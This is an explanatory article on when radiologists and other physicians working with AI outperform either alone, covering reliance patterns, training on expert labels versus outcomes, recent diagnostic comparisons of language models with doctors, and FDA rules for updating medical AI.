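# When experts and AI systems work well together, and when the collaboration degrades

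## What counts as successful collaboration between an expert and an AI system?

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system contribute to one result. In medicine, law and engineering, the person is often a specialist who may accept or reject the AI's prediction or recommendation. Most trials have been in medicine, so much of the evidence about such pairs comes from hospitals. Some AI systems now do the task better than the specialists who supervise them, which makes it harder to say whether the collaboration has succeeded.

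In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from old cases under four conditions: with the image only, with an AI's probability estimates added (say, a 70% probability of fluid around the lungs), with the patient's clinical history added, or with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so they measured accuracy by closeness to the pooled opinion of five senior chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, but seeing the clinical history did.

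Judging whether this collaboration succeeded requires scores for the expert alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The AI's own score shows that it gave the radiologists useful information, but on average they did not benefit from it. Comparing only the radiologists' scores with and without the advice would wrongly suggest that the AI had little to offer.

### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two standards of success. Augmentation means that the team does better than the expert alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the team does better than either the expert or the AI alone.

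Suppose a radiologist working alone gets 800 of 1,000 scans right, the AI alone gets 900, and the radiologist with the AI's advice gets 860. The team has achieved augmentation, since it makes 60 fewer errors than the radiologist alone, but not synergy, since it makes 40 more errors than the AI alone. If the AI alone had scored only 750, the team's 860 would also count as synergy. The two tests differ only when the AI is more accurate than the expert, because otherwise a team that beats the expert also beats the AI.

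"AI helps doctors" and "doctors drag the AI down" can both be true of one study, because the first claim compares the team with the doctors alone and the second compares it with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a similar case outside medicine, in which online workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The workers alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the workers with the AI's advice 69%. A company selling the tool could truthfully advertise a gain of 14 percentage points, even though a company already running the AI by itself would lose 4 points by adding the workers. When the same experimental design was used with pictures of birds to classify, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%, a synergy of 9 points over the people alone.

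The hotel-review result is the more typical one. On average, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed augmentation without synergy, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer experiments with generative AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the newer analysis come with a score for the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can show that AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI.

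The right standard depends on which options are available. If the law or medical ethics rules out a decision by the AI alone, a hospital has to choose between a doctor with the tool and a doctor without it, so augmentation, which compares those two, is the right test. But when the AI could act alone, augmentation is too easy a test because it leaves out the strongest alternative, the AI by itself.

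A locked system doesn't change after release, so a score from last year still describes it. Developers retrain an updated system on new data, and each retraining can change how often it errs and on which cases.

### Working arrangements

"A radiologist with AI" can mean several arrangements, and a score for one may not hold for another. In the simplest arrangement, the expert sees the case and the AI's advice together, then makes a judgment.

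The advice can also come after the expert's own judgment. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care physicians looked for air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They recorded a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's heatmap, which marks suspicious areas, and recorded a final diagnosis. This order keeps the first judgment free of the AI's influence and leaves a record of it, but the expert has to look at every image twice.

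An institution may instead let the AI propose each decision and require a person to approve it. This person is "in the loop", meaning that nothing takes effect until a human has approved or made the decision. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) states the usual hope, that the person will complement the AI. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for having people sign off on consequential decisions, which is that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for them. A person "on the loop" monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene. This takes less effort, but many cases pass without an expert looking at them.

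Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and hands the others to an expert. Only one of them produces the final judgment on each case, so there is no disagreement to settle. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes this from "judgment integration", in which both the human and the AI assess the case and somebody must combine the two answers.

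In independent double reading, two readers judge the same case without seeing each other's answer, and a fixed procedure, such as a third opinion, settles any disagreement. An AI can replace one of the readers. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* places such arrangements on a range from voting, where human and machine never interact, to a rich exchange between them.

Actual programmes mix these forms. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,915 women, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. This resembles deferral because the AI determines how much human attention a case receives, but unlike in deferral, a radiologist still reads every image.

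### The eight reliance patterns

Teams can reach the same accuracy through very different behaviour. To see what happened, a researcher needs to know whether the expert's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right in every case. That gives eight possible combinations, called reliance patterns. The table uses Campagner and colleagues' names for them. Its last column shows counts from a study in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first unaided and then with advice from a simulated AI.

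| Expert's first judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Decisions in the knee study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 947 |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
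| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 |

Two of these patterns matter most, because in both the final answer was wrong even though either the expert or the AI had the right one. In detrimental over-reliance, the expert drops a correct answer after getting wrong advice, while in detrimental self-reliance, the expert keeps a wrong answer and rejects correct advice. In the knee study, radiologists stuck to a wrong answer 238 times and were misled by wrong advice 21 times, although warnings about AI in medicine tend to focus on experts being misled.

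The counts also explain the scores. The radiologists alone were right in 76% of decisions, the AI in 80% and the team in 77%. Across all the decisions, 47 wrong first answers became right and 32 right ones became wrong, a net gain of 15. The AI alone would have got 46 more right than the team did. So there was augmentation, though by a margin so thin that it may be noise, and there was no synergy. (The published counts add up to 1,548, whereas 12 radiologists and 120 lesions should give 1,440, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

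"Beneficial over-reliance" is an odd name for taking good advice, and other researchers use the same words differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Campagner and colleagues call rejecting correct advice detrimental self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the four patterns in which the expert's first judgment and the advice disagree and the final decision matches one of them. It reasonably excludes cases where the expert and AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the expert relied on the AI or already held the same view.

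The patterns describe behaviour without identifying its causes. Terms such as automation bias and algorithm aversion do include a cause. Automation bias means accepting wrong advice because a machine gave it, and algorithm aversion means rejecting advice for the same reason. A radiologist who overrides the AI, meaning that the final decision differs from its advice, may be averse to algorithms or may have seen something in the image.

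### What accuracy leaves out

A single accuracy figure treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equal, so it can hide a gain on one and a loss on the other. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports both results for three radiologists who read X-rays for a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into another. On specificity, the share of unaffected children correctly cleared, the radiologists and AI together reached 93%, compared with 77.1% for the radiologists alone and 81.7% for the AI alone. The team did better than either, which is synergy, although one radiologist with a very low starting score contributed much of the gain. On sensitivity, the share of affected children correctly identified, the team reached 47.6%, slightly below the radiologists' 49.7% and far below the AI's 81.7%.

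Accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the experts' time the work takes. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that in a randomised mammography trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44.3%, and cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. A screening service short of radiologists might welcome that saving even if detection had stayed the same.

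The number of cancers found at screening is only an indirect measure of what happens to patients afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore used the MASAI trial to count interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). AI support was "non-inferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show synergy, but it can show whether a service can use fewer human readings without leaving more cancers undetected.

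An average can also hide unfairness. Suppose an expert diagnoses 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, with 80% accuracy in both. With AI advice, accuracy rises to 86% in the larger group and falls to 70% in the smaller. Overall accuracy improves to 84.4%, so a study that reported only that figure would record a success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise this objection to using synergy as the sole measure.

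They also include the resources that collaboration uses, such as time, in a formula. Let Δ be the reduction in error rate from the team's better member to the team, and let c be the resources the interaction uses. The net gain is Δ − λc, where λ is the smallest improvement per unit of c that the institution will accept. Suppose that the AI alone errs in 10% of cases, the radiologist alone in more, and the team in 8%, and that the team needs four extra minutes per case. Then Δ is 2 percentage points, or half a point per extra minute. A hospital that requires one point per minute would reject this team even though it achieved synergy. Using the formula requires choosing λ, and institutions with different stakes and staffing can reasonably choose different values.

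### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

Researchers can calculate synergy only for past cases, once they know the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues ask how a good past score helps a patient whose correct diagnosis is not yet known. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. They treat the expert, the AI and the rules for their interaction as a single process. If that process is reliable, the patient is justified in accepting the team's diagnosis. A record of synergy is evidence of reliability because it suggests that either member alone would have done worse.

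Evidence of synergy, where a team outperforms both the expert and the AI working alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging a collaboration reliable. An expert who always deferred to a perfect AI would be part of a very reliable process, even though the team could not outscore the AI. Two poor performers can achieve synergy and still perform poorly together. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want evidence that the task and the data fit the scientific standards of the field, and that the institution trains its staff, audits errors and controls software updates. They describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The two usually agree, so combining them adds little accuracy, and each extra round of checking delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory can still be reliable through peer review,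 proficiency tests and strict limits on when it uses the tool.

Ferrario and colleagues argue convincingly against treating synergy as a pass mark, but their argument is less useful for choosing between a team and an AI that outperforms it. Both may be reliable enough to justify believing their diagnoses, but the patient would still have reason to prefer the one that errs less often, unless cost, fairness or accountability outweighs that advantage. Ferrario and colleagues also offer no general rule for weighing the different kinds of evidence. They hold that the weights depend on the setting, so two regulators could read the same file and disagree. They are more definite about updated systems. They hold that a record of synergy belongs to a particular task, interaction and AI, and that if an update makes the team's performance unstable, the old record becomes a weaker reason to trust the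 next diagnosis.

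## Can a system that keeps learning from data outperform the specialists who oversee it?

Simple formulas matched specialists decades before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee will reoffend or a trainee will pass a course. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and forms a judgment, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did as well as the experts or better.

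Later reviews also favoured formulas over experts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 comparisons and called the formal method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert's. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The two were therefore about equally accurate in roughly half the studies, but even then the formula is preferable where it costs less to run.

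These formulas took over only part of the experts' work. People had often gathered the facts, by interviewing a patient or judging how severe a symptom was. The formula then combined the facts into a prediction, the step at which the experts were weaker.

### A copy of the expert can beat the expert

*Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) found that most formulas fitted to imitate clinicians' judgments were more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had read the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and estimated whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

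The formula can outperform the clinician because it is consistent. A clinician who sees the same scores twice may give two different answers, perhaps from tiredness or because the previous patient is still on their mind. The formula captures how the clinician usually weighs each score and leaves out this variation. It also leaves out any real insight that doesn't fit a fixed weighting, so it does better only when the clinician's inconsistency causes more errors than that insight prevents.

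Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, reported the size of the effect in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He measured accuracy by the correlation between the judgments and the patients' diagnoses, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The clinicians averaged 0.28 and the formulas that copied them averaged 0.31. Formulas with random weights reached 0.30, even though only the direction of each score's effect was right. This suggests that the clinicians' useful knowledge was mostly about which scores mattered and in which direction.

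A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses did much better, with a correlation of 0.46 on new patients. Consistently copying the experts had improved on their accuracy by 0.03, and learning from the actual diagnoses added another 0.15. Clinicians who knew the patients better had made those diagnoses, so even this formula was learning from experts.

### What a system can learn from experts' labels

Many medical AI systems learn the way Goldberg's formulas did. Their developers collect past cases, label each one with an expert's answer, and train the system to predict the label. Such a system can become better than the experts who labeled its cases if those experts make different mistakes from one another.

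Suppose five radiologists each get 80% of scans right, and their errors are independent, so one reader's mistake on a scan doesn't make another's more likely. If they decide by majority vote, the group is right when at least three of them are. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(5,k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(5−k), where C(5,k) is the number of ways to pick k readers out of five. Adding the chances for three, four and five gives 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 94%.

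Now suppose that all five share the same error on 10% of scans, perhaps because they learned to dismiss a certain faint shadow as harmless. If each reader is right on 80% of all scans, each must be right on about 89% of the remaining scans (80 out of every 90). A majority vote raises accuracy on those remaining scans to 98.8%. The group's overall accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.988, or about 89%, and adding more readers who share the error cannot raise it above 90%.

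| Number of readers voting | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if all share the same error on 10% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.95% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

An AI system can get the benefit of a majority vote among radiologists even if only one radiologist labelled each scan. With the usual training methods, its output for a scan moves towards the share of radiologists who would label similar scans as cancer. Suppose radiologists recognise cancer 80% of the time and wrongly see it in 20% of healthy scans. With enough examples, the output approaches 0.8 for scans with cancer and 0.2 for healthy scans. Classifying every output above 0.5 as cancer then gives the right answer for both, although one in five labels was wrong.

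A system trained on radiologists' labels can average out their mistakes only if those mistakes are scattered at random among similar scans. If nearly every radiologist dismisses a faint shadow that is a sign of disease, the system learns that scans with that shadow are healthy. More labels of the same kind only make it more confident in the error.

Shared errors are also hard to find in testing. If experts with the same training write the answer key, the system and the key will misread a faint shadow in the same way, and the test will mark the system's answer correct. For the same reason, the panel of senior radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment could not reveal a mistake that all its members made.

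### What changes when the system learns from outcomes

A biopsy's result does not depend on what a radiologist thought of the faint shadow. If biopsies show that many patients with the shadow have cancer, a system that trains on the results can learn to treat it as a warning sign. The 90% ceiling disappears because the experts' opinion no longer defines the right answer. The system is still limited by how much the scan can reveal. If two patients have identical scans and only one has cancer, the system can't tell them apart, however many scans it trains on.

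Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on knee X-rays in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a standard scale, yet Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The additional pain might have come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues trained a system to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between the two groups, while the system's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained pain-related signs that the grading scale did not capture, and a system trained to reproduce the grades would have been unlikely to learn them.

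The choice of outcome to predict matters, though. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a system that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. The system predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the system rated Black patients as less in need and could choose the wrong patients even when its cost predictions were accurate.

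### Why outcome data are incomplete

A hospital usually learns whether a patient has cancer only if a doctor ordered a biopsy, and a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge released that person. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. The system can therefore learn only from outcomes selected by the same experts it might outperform.

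Suppose 1,000 patients have records showing the same age, symptoms and lump size. The doctor biopsies the 300 whose lumps feel hard, a detail that nobody writes down, and finds cancer in 90 of them. Of the other 700, 14 also have cancer, so the true rate is 104 in 1,000, or 10.4%. A system trained only on the biopsied patients will estimate the risk at 30% for everyone with such a record, because the records don't show that the doctor chose whom to biopsy by how hard the lump felt.

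Developers could instead count every patient without a biopsy as healthy. The estimate would then be 9%, which is more accurate, but the system would learn that the 14 missed patients were healthy. If doctors never biopsied a certain kind of patient, the system would learn that such patients never have cancer. That would bring back the shared-error ceiling, even though the training data came from biopsies.

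Researchers can sometimes get around the problem by using differences between experts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where some judges released many more defendants than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of defendants, strict judges release 80%, and both see similar cases. The court knows whether each released defendant missed a court date. Researchers can therefore let an algorithm choose which of the people released by the lenient judges to detain until its release rate also falls to 80%, then compare missed court dates between the people it would still release and those the strict judges released. The paper estimates that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about a quarter without detaining more people, or detain about 40% fewer people without more missed dates. The method can only test decisions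 to detain more people than the most lenient judges did, because nobody knows what the people those judges detained would have done if released.

Treatment causes a related difficulty because it changes the outcome the system is supposed to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example in which a system trained on pneumonia patients' records learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

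Outcomes can also arrive late or not at all. A system that learns from five-year survival can use only patients who began treatment at least five years ago, and some of their treatments may no longer be used. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Some patients move away or change hospitals, and those missing from the records may differ from those who remain.

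Patients and medical practice keep changing. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at the University of Michigan's hospital that warned staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the system was raising false alarms. Retraining on newer data can correct such a fault, but only after enough new cases have come in. Once doctors follow an AI's advice, that advice also affects the new data.

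Rare diseases are difficult simply because there are few examples to learn from. If one patient in 10,000 has a disease, a million records contain about 100 examples, which developers must divide between training and testing. If they set aside 30 for testing and the system recognises all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/30, or 10%, by a common statistical rule. A specialist may not have seen many cases either, but may not need many because they can draw on knowledge of how the disease works.

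### Recent comparisons with physicians

Large language models, which learn mainly from text, have allowed much broader direct comparisons with physicians. A radiology system answers one kind of question about one kind of image, while a language model can read a patient's notes and suggest a diagnosis from almost any part of medicine. Its training text includes textbooks and published cases with confirmed diagnoses, so it learns from both expert opinion and outcomes.

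Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, on 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two experienced internal-medicine physicians read the same written records and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians then scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

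| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, o1 succeeded on 51 patients and the physicians on 42 and 38. By admission, when much more information was available, o1 led the better physician by only two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not the third. The two scorers gave identical marks only 54% of the time, which makes small gaps harder to interpret.

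The cases came from real patients, but the physicians could not see, question or examine them, so they lacked information that doctors normally use, such as how distressed a patient looks or sounds. The o1 model lacked it too, but its absence put the physicians at a greater disadvantage because they know how to use it. The records also included the work of the nurses and doctors who had met the patients, and the AI depended on that work, just as Meehl's formulas had depended on facts that people collected.

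Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The *Science* paper more cautiously describes the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and notes that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, rather than find the exact diagnosis. Nobody used o1's answers in treatment, so the experiment cannot show whether using them would have improved the patients' recovery.

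Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has to gather its own information. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an early version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that each began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asked questions and ordered tests, paying a notional price for each test, until ready to name one diagnosis.

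A second AI, called the Gatekeeper, held the full case and released a finding only in reply to a specific request. When asked for a test the original doctors had not done, the Gatekeeper invented a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order. A third AI compared the final diagnosis with the published one. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found eight that might be problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

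The Orchestrator has one language model play five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. In the 2025 version, the system reached 80% accuracy, or 85.5% when set to ignore cost, while physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the five roles but spent $7,850 per case on tests. With them, it scored 79.9% and spent $2,397. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the underlying model, and the roles mainly reduced spending on tests.

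Medical Economics reported that those physicians had no textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, which is an unusual handicap. The version that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 let physicians use reference materials, including the internet, and used a newer model, GPT-5. According to the passages quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system solved 83.2% of the journal cases, and the generalist physicians solved 36.1% with references. Physicians without references solved 22%. The system therefore solved about 2.3 times as many cases as physicians who could look things up, and the headline figure of "four times" holds only against those who could not.

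The *Science* paper also included 325 simulations built from emergency-department records, which answers the objection that the journal's cases are too unusual to matter. The system scored 80.3% on these simulations and the physicians 46.8%, a smaller gap than on the journal's cases but still a large one. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reported that the system's tests would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

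PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику* pointed out that no specialists took part and each physician worked alone. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally call in a cardiologist or a neurologist, and each journal case has a published answer only because some group of doctors eventually found it. The result shows that the AI beats a generalist who has nobody to ask, which is useful for a clinic with no specialists nearby, but it leaves open whether the AI beats hospital doctors who can consult specialists.

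The emergency evidence is also narrower than it looks, because the database behind Microsoft's 325 cases and the 76 patients in the o1 study come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Microsoft's next test, on sorting patients in the emergency waiting room by urgency, will also take place there, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). That test will at least involve patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

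*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played patients in 159 invented scenarios, typing messages without knowing whether AMIE or a physician was replying. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than the physicians. Specialists who reviewed the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy.

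*In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors do not normally see patients by text chat. The physicians could not examine the actors or hear their voices, and few had much practice at consulting by typed message, while AMIE had trained on many simulated dialogues of that kind. AMIE's high ratings for empathy may partly reflect its longer and more careful replies, which a busy person finds hard to type.

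| System | Cases | What the physicians went without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76 real emergency patients, from written records | Seeing, questioning or examining the patient | 67% against 50% and 55% at triage |
| Microsoft's Orchestrator | 304 simulations of published cases | Specialists, colleagues and a real patient | 83% against 36% |
| Microsoft's Orchestrator | 325 simulations from emergency records | Specialists, colleagues and a real patient | 80% against 47% |
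| AMIE | 159 scenarios with actors | Examination, voice and sight | AMIE more accurate than 20 primary care physicians |

### Where specialists still match or beat AI

The most senior doctors have often done better than these results suggest. Berghea and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues, who pooled 83 studies of generative AI and found an average diagnostic accuracy of 52.1%. The AI systems did about as well as non-expert physicians but trailed expert physicians by 15.8 percentage points. Many of those studies tested models that are now several generations old, so the average is a poor guide to current systems. The difference between experts and non-experts remains more informative, because it shows how much a finding of "better than doctors" depends on which doctors take part. The physicians in the Microsoft study were generalists, and those in the AMIE study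 worked in primary care.

Even the o1 study found no clear difference between the model and physicians on several tests. On 18 teaching cases, the researchers asked o1-preview, an earlier release of the model, for possible diagnoses at triage and counted how many of the dangerous "cannot-miss" ones it listed. Its score was not significantly higher than that of senior or junior physicians. On six older diagnostic cases, its median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources, but with so few cases the difference could have been due to chance. Its clearest advantage was on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where it scored 89% and the physicians scored 34%. Most of the physicians' scores in these written tests came from earlier studies, so the physicians and the model did not take the tests under identical conditions.

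An early version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), overstated this evidence. It claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", although its results already included a tie on cannot-miss diagnoses. The version in *Science* dropped "superhuman" from the title.

General-purpose language models are still weaker with images and other non-text information, according to the studies that Brodeur and colleagues cite. Systems built for one kind of image are stronger, but some specialists still outperform them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, roughly one radiologist in five did at least as well as the AI. A hospital deciding whether to rely on such a system would want to know whether its own radiologists are in that fifth.

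### How medical AI is updated after release

Most medical AI systems are locked, so a misdiagnosis on Monday has no effect on the system's answers on Tuesday. They can improve only when the manufacturer releases a new version, whereas a system that learned from every patient might be expected to pull steadily ahead of the specialists who oversee it.

Regulation is part of the reason. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including diagnostic software, based on evidence about a particular version. Manufacturers normally have to apply again if they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from untested changes, but also gives manufacturers a reason not to update a system when better training data become available.

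A manufacturer can describe future changes to its system in its first application to the FDA, using a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. The plan lists the specific changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system and test the result, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

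Suppose a company sells software that detects nodules in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new models of scanner. The plan could let the company release the new version to hospitals only if it finds at least 92% of the nodules in a separate set of 2,000 scans, with no more false alarms than the previous version. The company could not use this plan to start detecting heart disease, because that would change the purpose the FDA authorised.

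The FDA accepted such a plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Manufacturers can choose whether to submit a plan. The guidance allows software to update automatically, and allows versions that adapt to a single hospital's data, so a system that keeps learning is legally possible. The manufacturer still has to say in advance what may change and how it will check each change, which is difficult when a system's behaviour could change in ways nobody predicted. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, changes that a provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

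Developers of general-purpose language models replace them every few months with versions trained on more data or by better methods, mostly without feedback from hospitals about what happened to particular patients. The gains can be large but are not guaranteed. On the same 70 published cases, GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, and o1-preview did so 88.6% of the time. By contrast, Microsoft's Orchestrator scored between 80% and 85.5% on the journal cases with o3, depending on its settings, and 83.2% in the later study with GPT-5. The settings may have differed, so these scores do not rule out an improvement, but a hospital would have needed to run the test again to confirm one.

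## Under what conditions can an expert and an AI system together beat both alone?

An AI system that outscores its overseers still makes mistakes, and the overseers get some of those cases right. In the knee MRI study, the radiologist, the AI or both were right in about 95% of decisions, so a team that always chose the correct member's answer would have scored about 95%. The actual team scored 77%, below the AI's 80%. Whether a team beats both of its members therefore depends largely on how it resolves disagreements.

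### What overrides add and take away

A three-digit code represents each reliance pattern. The digits show, in order, whether the expert's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 101, for example, the expert was right, the AI was wrong, and the final decision was right. Each code also stands for the share of cases that follow its pattern.

The team is right in patterns 111, 101, 011 and 001, and the AI is right in 111, 110, 011 and 010. Subtracting the AI's total from the team's cancels 111 and 011, which leaves:

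Team − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

The expert is right in 111, 110, 101 and 100, so the same subtraction gives:

Team − expert = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

The team's gain over the AI alone includes the expert's correct overrides (101) minus the wrong ones (010). Its gain over the expert alone includes the good advice the expert took (011) minus the bad advice taken (100). Both totals also include 001 − 110, which covers the unusual cases in which the expert and the AI agreed but the final decision went the other way. Synergy requires both totals to be positive.

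Campagner and colleagues prove a simpler result for teams that always keep an answer the expert and the AI share, so that 001 and 110 are both zero. Such a team achieves synergy exactly when two conditions hold. The first, human correction, is that when the final decision follows the expert against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right (101 > 010). The second, algorithmic correction, is that when the final decision follows the AI against the expert, the expert is wrong more often than right (011 > 100).

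If the AI is more accurate than the expert, human correction (the team beating the AI alone) is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the expert. A hospital whose AI outperforms its radiologists can check whether they were right more than half the time when they overrode it. Algorithmic correction (the team beating the expert alone) is much easier to achieve with a strong AI. An expert can achieve it without any skill by always following the AI, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why such a person should be involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside.

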